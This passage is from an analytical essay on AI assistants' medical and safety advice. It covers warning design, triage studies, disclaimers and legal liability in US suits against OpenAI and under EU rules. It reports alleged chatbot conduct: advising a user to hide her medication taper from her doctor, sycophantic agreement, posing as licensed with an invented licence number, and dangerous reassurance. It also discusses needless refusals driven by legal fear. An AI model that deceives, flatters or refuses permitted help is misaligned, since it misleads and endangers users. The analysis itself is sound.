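Users first have to give the assistant the relevant facts. They then have to notice the warning, believe it applies to them, remember it when they reach the dangerous step, and be able to follow it. Someone who skims an answer for a number may miss the warning that follows it. Others may forget a warning they read days before doing the job, or know they need a voltage tester but not have one.

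If the five steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(safe act) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time and the advice itself is correct 95% of the time. Then only about 56 people in 100 get correct advice and act on it safely. Raising the accuracy of the advice to 99% would add about two people, whereas getting 99% of users to notice the warning would add about six. These figures are invented, and the steps aren't really independent, since a person who believes a warning is more likely to remember it. Many people who miss a step come to no harm. But if a developer improves only the accuracy of the advice, further improvements will soon prevent few additional accidents.

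### The Oxford study

The best evidence on how people use medical answers comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical situations, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant had to imagine being the patient, choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they based that choice on.

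Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient might reasonably suspect. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

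| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

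Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That describes the results for naming conditions well. But to be safe, a patient needs to know whether to call an ambulance, even if he can't name his illness, and the models alone were right about that only 56% of the time on average. Some of the bad decisions therefore probably came from the models' own errors.

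### Where the conversations broke down

Participants often left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical AI usually miss this problem because they present a case that somebody has already organized. It proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

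Even when a model mentioned the right condition, many participants didn't pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The advice was also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number, neither of which is useful in Britain. A few participants noticed errors and steered the conversation back, but one said they had made a decision because the AI seemed confident.

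The participants weren't ill, and each was paid £2.25. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone reading about them, though they may also be frightened or in pain. The study ran from August to October 2024, so the models are long out of date. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an earlier study, apparently this one, used an older version of ChatGPT and the company had since dealt with some of the concerns.

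There appears to be no newer randomised trial testing whether current models help the public more. Current models have more medical knowledge, but Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99% of the time when tested without users, so more knowledge would not have helped its users much. Models that ask better questions and commit to one clear recommendation might help more.

Simulated users can't easily replace real ones in these studies. When Bean and colleagues had AI models play the patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario had no relationship to how well real people did on it. That is a reason for caution about other experiments with simulated users, including KNOWSIM.

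### How well chatbots judge urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a Mount Sinai study published the following month, found that ChatGPT Health underrated 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Sam Nelson's parents later cited the study in their lawsuit.

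That percentage comes from very few cases. All 64 responses were about either worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses, about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error. It also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that needed only rest at home, mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment.

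The asthma answers show that a warning can fail when reassurance follows it. ChatGPT Health pointed out that a test result was an early sign of poor breathing, then reassured the patient that he could still speak in full sentences. Nelson's last conversation also included a correct warning followed by advice that undercut it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested what happened when the patient added that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of the changed recommendations were still acceptable, but the result is worrying for home users, who often ask their families first.

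Brianna Bower, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and was misleading about its real-world performance. In the study, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and could not ask a question first.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that objection on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original wording and the four letters, the models underrated the emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the same cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but asked for a single letter, it fell to 21%.

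Every free answer that counted as a failure still told the patient to see a doctor soon, generally the same day. Many also told him to go to the emergency department if a test came back high or his symptoms returned, but the graders had to ignore that advice. A physician who reviewed some of the answers doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. So OpenAI's objection has some merit, and 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in practice.

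But a conditional answer leaves more for the patient to do. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Someone who reads "go now if your ketones are high" must be able to measure ketones and understand the result. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 36% of American adults had basic health literacy or less in a national assessment published in 2006. The better answers to the diabetes case told the patient to go if he couldn't check his ketones.

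*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on a different test, which used questions about breathing problems. It found that GPT-5.5 underrated the risk in 8% of the 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

Alternatives to AI assistants also make mistakes. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to an emergency department. The British health service's online symptom checker sent one of them, a sudden form of glaucoma that threatens sight, to a telephone nurse. Five cases are too few to rank the services, but they show that an official tool can miss an emergency that a chatbot catches.

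A developer may be able to improve these judgements just by adding an instruction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the model to reason like a front-line clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs treatment. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90% of the 60 cases, up from 74% for free-text answers without it. They ran this test only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

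### Believing a wrong answer

A fluent answer gives readers few clues that it is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

People catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations, five of which contained bad advice. Depending on the conversation, 11% to 36% of participants judged the bad advice accurate. They did best on heartburn and worst on a headache with disturbed vision, which is the more dangerous of the two to get wrong. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference, and people who felt sure of their health knowledge were no better at spotting bad advice. Denecke and Gabarron decided which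 advice was accurate without a clinician's review, so the percentages are rough.

Ordinary readers may also miss differences between good and better answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to patients clearly above Gemini's and Claude's, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. With so few raters, this result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the finding that Copilot users preferred replies above their own level.

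A cited source lets users check an answer, but it can also make them more likely to accept a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this on 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an AI model's help. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time when they didn't. But when the model's advice was wrong, physicians who had been right on their own kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting source, and 35% of the time if it had one.

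An amateur has less knowledge to help him recognize a wrong answer. A link to a genuine page about ceiling lights can make a wrong answer about his own ceiling more convincing, so he also needs to know what the page doesn't cover.

### Disclaimers

AI companies have also relied heavily on disclaimers that the assistant isn't a doctor, but these have nearly vanished from the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The fall that the Petrie-Flom Center reported, from about 26% to under 1%, was steady, with rates of 12.4% for 2023 models and 7.5% for 2024 models. Disclaimers were especially rare on questions about the safety of medicines, at 2.5% across all years.

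The fall is less alarming than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor and had only one model for 2022. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They found that 97% of 908 answers from four models in July 2025 told the user to consult a professional. So the models had mostly stopped giving disclaimers about themselves but still referred users to professionals, which is more useful.

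Assistants can also be less cautious when the user sends a picture. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but in 28% of answers that involved images.

It isn't clear that disclaimers change what people do. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Reis and colleagues cite one earlier study in which disclaimers had little effect and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. A user who reads "I am not a doctor" already knew that, and still can't tell from it which part of the answer might be wrong.

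### What makes a warning work

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line notice with a series of cards about the risks of AI models. Some of the 500 participants saw the cards, and the rest saw only the notice. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by just under half a standard deviation, and cards specifically about health lowered it further.

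But the cards didn't make participants more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Those who already knew more about AI gained confidence, and those who dislike analytical thinking lost some. Becoming more suspicious of everything an assistant writes doesn't tell a person which sentences to doubt. The effect on trust may also be weaker outside the experiment, where people don't have to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance.

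Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers, which found that messages that use fear generally work, but work better when they also tell people how to respond. Psychologists who study product labels have reached similar conclusions. In a 1987 paper, the American psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues reported that people following written instructions for mixing chemicals were more likely to put on protective gear when the warning came before the instructions than after them. In a later experiment, people were far more likely to comply if the gear was within reach than if they had to fetch it from another room.

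A good warning is specific, comes before the dangerous step, and includes the consequence and what to do. Specific details help users see that the warning applies to them. Many people follow instructions as they read, so someone working on a light may have taken the cover off before reaching a warning in the last paragraph. Knowing the consequence gives users a reason to accept the inconvenience of taking precautions, and those precautions have to be possible with what they have.

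### Why too many warnings fail

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 household questions, 20 of which involve a serious danger. If it adds a warning to every answer, a warning means a 2% chance of serious danger, which is what the user would have assumed without it. If it warns only on those 20 answers and 40 others, a warning means a one-in-three chance. A user can safely ignore the first assistant's warnings 98% of the time, so he has stopped reading them by the time one matters.

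Trained professionals dismiss warnings too. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Overriding them was often correct because many were irrelevant to the patient, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss a relevant one.

In Reis and colleagues' study, about a third of the patients' questions weren't urgent, yet nearly every answer recommended a professional, so patients could learn little from that recommendation alone. The models partly solved this problem by urging immediate care mostly in serious cases. Only 15 of the 213 answers that did so were replies to non-urgent questions, so patients had good reason to take them seriously.

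An assistant that warns less often will sometimes leave out a hazard that turns out to matter. It can reduce that risk by cutting warnings about trivial harms or well-known hazards and keeping those about mistakes that could be severe or hard to notice. If several serious hazards remain, it can put each warning next to the relevant step instead of listing them all at the top.

### A vague caution rewritten

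Suppose a woman asks how long to heat a frozen lasagne. The assistant gives her a temperature and a time, and ends with "Always take care when using glassware in the oven." Her lasagne is in a glass dish, which may already be in the oven when she reads this. The assistant hasn't explained what taking care involves, so she will probably just put on oven gloves.

A better answer would start like this: "Is the lasagne in a glass dish? If so, don't put it in the oven straight from the freezer, because the glass can shatter. Thaw it in the fridge overnight, then leave it on the counter while the oven heats up." It would then give the temperature and time.

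The new version is longer, but she can tell at once whether it applies to her. It still doesn't give her a safe way to cook the lasagne, so if she wants to eat tonight, she may be tempted to take the chance. The assistant should add that she can ease the frozen lasagne into a metal tin instead.

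## Who is legally responsible when advice leads to an accident

If the woman's glass dish shatters and cuts her, she may be able to sue the company whose assistant told her only to take care. That depends on the kind of claim she brings, and American courts have so far decided very little about such claims against AI companies.

When an accident hurts somebody else, the user is often the easiest person to sue, because people can be liable for carelessness even if they meant no harm. A landlord who wires a socket badly may owe damages if it burns a tenant. He could then argue that the AI company, or the operator whose chatbot he used, should pay a share.

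### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he takes a blood thinner and asks whether he can add a common anti-inflammatory painkiller. The assistant says yes, and he has a serious bleed.

He could sue for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. He would have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it fell short, and that this caused his injury. One American test of reasonable care, from a 1947 case about a barge, is that a company should take a precaution if

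B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury, P × L is $100 per answer, far more than a one-sentence warning costs to produce. But B should also include the harm an extra warning does by teaching people to skip warnings.

The man's own carelessness would reduce what he gets. If a California jury put 30% of the fault on him for ignoring the leaflet in the packet, $1 million in damages would become $700,000. Many other states give nothing to someone who was mostly at fault, and a few give nothing to someone who was even slightly at fault.

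He could also claim that the assistant is a product with a *defective design*. A company can lose this kind of claim even if it was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The user's share of the fault also reduces the damages in these claims. The company can escape liability altogether if he used the product in a way it couldn't have foreseen, which lawyers call misuse even when the user meant no harm. It would be hard for the company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a question about medicines, since millions of people ask them.

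A *failure to warn* claim requires that the company knew or should have known about a danger and gave no warning or an inadequate one. The claim is weak if the user already knew of the danger or would have ignored any warning, because a better warning would not have prevented the accident.

*Unlicensed practice* means doing work that state law reserves for licensed people, such as doctors. Enforcement is mainly up to the state, so injured users attach the violation to another claim. One such claim is *negligence per se*, in which breaking a safety law counts towards proving carelessness. Another is a claim under California's unfair competition law, which plaintiffs have used to accuse OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes the theories in that case as untested. A user's consent doesn't make unlicensed practice lawful, but the user's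 own fault can reduce the damages.

### Four medical suits against OpenAI

Sam Nelson's parents bring all four kinds of claim and a wrongful death claim. According to Bloomberg Law, they want damages and an order that OpenAI pause its healthcare products. EconoTimes reports that Bowen Wan's parents bring eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death, and want the court to order changes to ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice. According to Law360, they also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

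In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with a disorder of the nervous system and drew up a recovery plan. When he described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it allegedly suggested that he stay in his recliner and treat the problem as serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, he told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, which it allegedly called "not something dangerous". Hours after that, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused them.

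According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Winters in October 2024 to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh. By the following spring, he alleges, it was giving him specific instructions without that disclaimer. He had uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, so it had a good deal of information about him.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

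| Suit | Date | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson's parents | Filed 12 May 2026 | Pending in San Francisco Superior Court |
| Winters | Filed July 2026 | Pending there, as part of a coordinated group of ChatGPT suits |
| Rosenthal | Reported 16 October 2026 | Recently filed |
| Wan's parents | Filed 27 October 2026 | Recently filed in San Francisco Superior Court |

No court appears to have publicly ruled on the merits of any of these suits, so the accounts above remain allegations. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve earlier cases against OpenAI, mostly about suicide and delusions, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One court now handles the preparation for trial, but it hasn't decided who is right. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths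 Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI's public replies have been brief. Its spokesperson told CBS that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace a health professional, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). OpenAI's defense in another lawsuit is a better guide to what it may argue in court. In that case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

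That defence fits the medical suits less well. The gunman was a third party who meant to kill people, whereas Nelson told ChatGPT what he had taken and Wan told it she was reducing her medicine. Causation looks like a more promising defence. Nelson had been drinking, and people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medicine as prescribed. OpenAI could also point to the warnings Nelson received and to Winters's own account that relatives urged him to see a doctor. A jury might give that argument less weight if it found the assistant had talked him out of listening to them.

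State governments have a different route. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe, and cite dangerous medical advice as one example. This approach focuses more on what the company told the public than on what caused one person's injury.

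### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability began with physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the information in a book isn't a product. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments.

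The leading chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming emotionally dependent on a role-playing chatbot from Character.AI. His mother sued, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

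Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the company free to raise the defence again with more evidence, though some later summaries say she rejected it.

No appeals court has reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *AI in Health Care*. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

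If the San Francisco court adopts her distinction, the plaintiffs will have a stronger case if they attack how OpenAI built ChatGPT rather than particular sentences it produced. Nelson's parents can point to a memory feature that kept his drug preferences but not earlier warnings. The alleged advice that Wan hide her plan from her doctor is harder to classify, because lawyers could call it either an expression or the predictable result of training a model to agree with people.

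Section 230, a federal law, protects companies that run websites from liability for what other people post. It probably won't protect AI companies in the same way, because their own models generate the answers.

### What courts expect of pharmacists

Some legal scholars argue that courts can apply the duties they have already developed for pharmacists to AI drug advice, rather than create new ones. Pharmacists once had little responsibility beyond supplying what the doctor prescribed, but over the past few decades courts in several states have expected more of them.

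In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (Pennsylvania, 1986), a doctor prescribed a migraine drug for use every four hours without stating a maximum. Patricia Riff used dozens of doses and suffered toxic effects. The jury put 65% of the fault on the pharmacy. The court later held that the pharmacist should have made sure Riff understood the limit or contacted the doctor.

In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (Illinois, 2002), the pharmacy's computer had a record of Heidi Happel's allergy to a family of painkillers and flagged her new prescription, but the pharmacist overrode the alert without telling her or her doctor. The court weighed how foreseeable and likely the injury was against the burden of a warning and the consequences of requiring one. Because a warning would have taken one telephone call, the court recognised a narrow duty to warn when the pharmacy already has the relevant information.

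*Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994) concerned a customer who refilled prescriptions for a dangerous drug much faster than his doctor had directed. The court held that a pharmacist has a duty to stop refilling them in those circumstances. Several early refills suggest addiction, although a single one may only mean that the customer lost a bottle.

In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), CVS gave a patient a short list of a drug's side effects that left out a serious one. Pharmacies in Massachusetts, where the case was decided, don't normally have to warn of every side effect. But a patient could reasonably take this list as complete, so by providing it CVS had taken on a duty to get it right. The verdict was for $357,000.

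These cases suggest that an assistant should warn based on what it already knows, stop when a dangerous pattern appears, and not present partial information as complete. Winters had allegedly followed advice to keep still and then reported a new pain at the top of his leg. Together, these are a standard reason to suspect a blood clot. Applying a rule like Happel's would not require searching his medical history, because both facts were in the conversation.

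Wan's suit fits the rule from Hooks because she allegedly kept raising concerns about her taper. The last answer Nelson received fits Cottam because it identified the danger and then gave an amount as though the danger were under control.

### Where the comparison fails

A pharmacist knows whose prescription it is and has a checked record, while an assistant has only what the user typed, which may be wrong or about someone else, so it is unreasonable to hold an AI company responsible for overlooking a fact that nobody mentioned. If the man who ate sodium bromide never told ChatGPT he was talking about food, he could not have relied on Happel.

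The pharmacist also controls the pills. When he stops refilling a prescription, the customer has to find another source, so he can carry out the duty Hooks gives him. When an assistant stops answering, the user still has the pills but has less information. The assistant should therefore refuse more narrowly. It can decline to name another dose and keep talking about symptoms and where to get help.

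The court in Happel relied on how easily the pharmacist could have telephoned the doctor, but an assistant usually has no doctor to call, and someone buying drugs from a dealer has no prescriber. The assistant can warn only the user, who may be too intoxicated to understand the warning. Pharmacists are also licensed in one subject, whereas an assistant answers questions about medicines, wiring and servers, and the pharmacy cases offer little guidance on the last two.

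The lesson to take from Cottam is that an assistant should say when its answer is incomplete. Applying the case crudely could make answers worse, because a company afraid of omitting anything would list every side effect.

The cases also come from four states, none of them California, and some courts still give pharmacists much narrower duties. The cases are better used as evidence of what judges have found reasonable and practical than as rules that already bind OpenAI.

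### American laws on licensed advice

Most new state laws target chatbots that pose as professionals. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI companies to imply that health advice comes from a licensed person. Nelson died and Winters fell ill in 2025, before the law took effect, so it may not cover their claims. Wan's conversations about her taper took place after it took effect. But a chatbot can comply by making clear that it isn't a doctor and still write a dangerous tapering schedule.

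California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide, but the Petrie-Flom Center points out that it doesn't deal with drug combinations. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, and Nevada restricted AI in mental health care. ArentFox Schiff warns that tools that diagnose people or give them personal health plans may also fall under newer laws in Delaware and Tennessee. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its Medical Practice Act, alleging that the company's chatbots posed as licensed professionals and that one invented a licence number.

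A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, went further and proposed making companies liable when a chatbot gives substantive advice that only a licensed person may give, even if the company notifies users that they are talking to AI. This would deal with the dangerous schedule, but could also lead companies to withhold ordinary information about law and medicine.

The unlicensed-practice theory has already spread to legal advice. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, alleging that a woman used ChatGPT to challenge a settlement she had accepted and to file 21 motions, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The plaintiff is the user's opponent, so the user's own fault is no reason to reduce the damages in the same way.

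At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, but it has so far declined to regulate general consumer health chatbots. ArentFox Schiff reports that an FDA advisory committee is considering whether AI tools for mental health need review before they go on sale. For general assistants, injured users' lawsuits therefore provide much of the safety oversight that a regulator provides for medicines.

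### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of the *Garcia* question for the EU by explicitly treating software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use, but the user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the damages.

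It is less clear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective, because the directive says that information itself isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered the case of a reader who had a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The newspaper should have said minutes. The court held that, under the old directive, the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company may argue that its chatbot's answers are like the newspaper's advice. A claimant can reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, generates advice for one person from that person's own symptoms. The claimant's argument seems better, but no court has yet had to decide the question under the new rules.

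### How liability can make assistants less helpful

A company is much more likely to be sued over an answer than over a refusal. In the invented wall-socket example, it could be sued over the 10 accidents that followed careful answers, but probably not over the 28 that followed refusals.

Some of the remedies sought in the Winters suit would increase this pressure. According to ArentFox Schiff, he wants OpenAI to end conversations automatically in medical emergencies and to refuse all diagnosis and treatment. An assistant should tell a man with a blood clot to go to hospital, but if it then ends the conversation, he can't ask it what to do while he waits for the ambulance.

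ArentFox Schiff advises AI developers to adopt session limits, automatic referrals and "hard termination" for high-risk health conversations, and to have procedures for preserving conversation logs in case of litigation. This is sensible advice for a client who wants to avoid losing in court, but measures that reduce legal risk don't always prevent accidents.

A company can use chat logs to show that it gave a proper warning, and without them Nelson's mother could not have learned what her son had asked. But keeping logs may deter people from asking about drugs, and it creates other legal risks. In 2023 GoodRx, an American discount service for medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million after regulators accused it of sharing users' prescription data with companies including Facebook. Two ChatGPT users now allege in a proposed class action that outside contractors review millions of chats without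 consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Removing liability altogether would give companies less reason to spend money on preventing injuries, and families would bear the whole cost.

### What a workable standard might require

No American court has yet defined reasonable care for an AI system that gives this kind of advice, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. The center adds that AI companies lack the legal immunities that some states give to needle exchanges and poison centres. It wants assistants to refer people who ask about drugs to addiction specialists and harm reduction services.

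A court could start with what the user told the assistant. The company should be liable if its assistant ignores a dangerous combination or signs of an emergency in the user's message. If the user leaves out a fact that any competent adviser would ask for, such as what else the person has taken, the assistant should have to ask before it recommends a dose for that person. The company shouldn't be liable merely because the assistant failed to guess other facts the user left out.

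The court should also compare the answer with a realistic alternative. A company whose assistant told someone how to recognise an overdose should be able to defend itself by showing that a refusal would probably have left that person in more danger. Without that defence, refusing will always look safer to the company's lawyers. The same comparison would not have protected a company whose assistant suggested a dose of Xanax, because the assistant could have given every useful warning without suggesting a dose.

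Companies would need evidence that their systems usually meet the standard, since one conversation can't show whether a failure was a rare accident or a known weakness. Independent auditors could test for both dangerous answers and needless refusals and publish the results. Courts could then rely on those results instead of years of private chats. A saved warning about a user's past overdose would be enough to support a duty to notice dangerous patterns.
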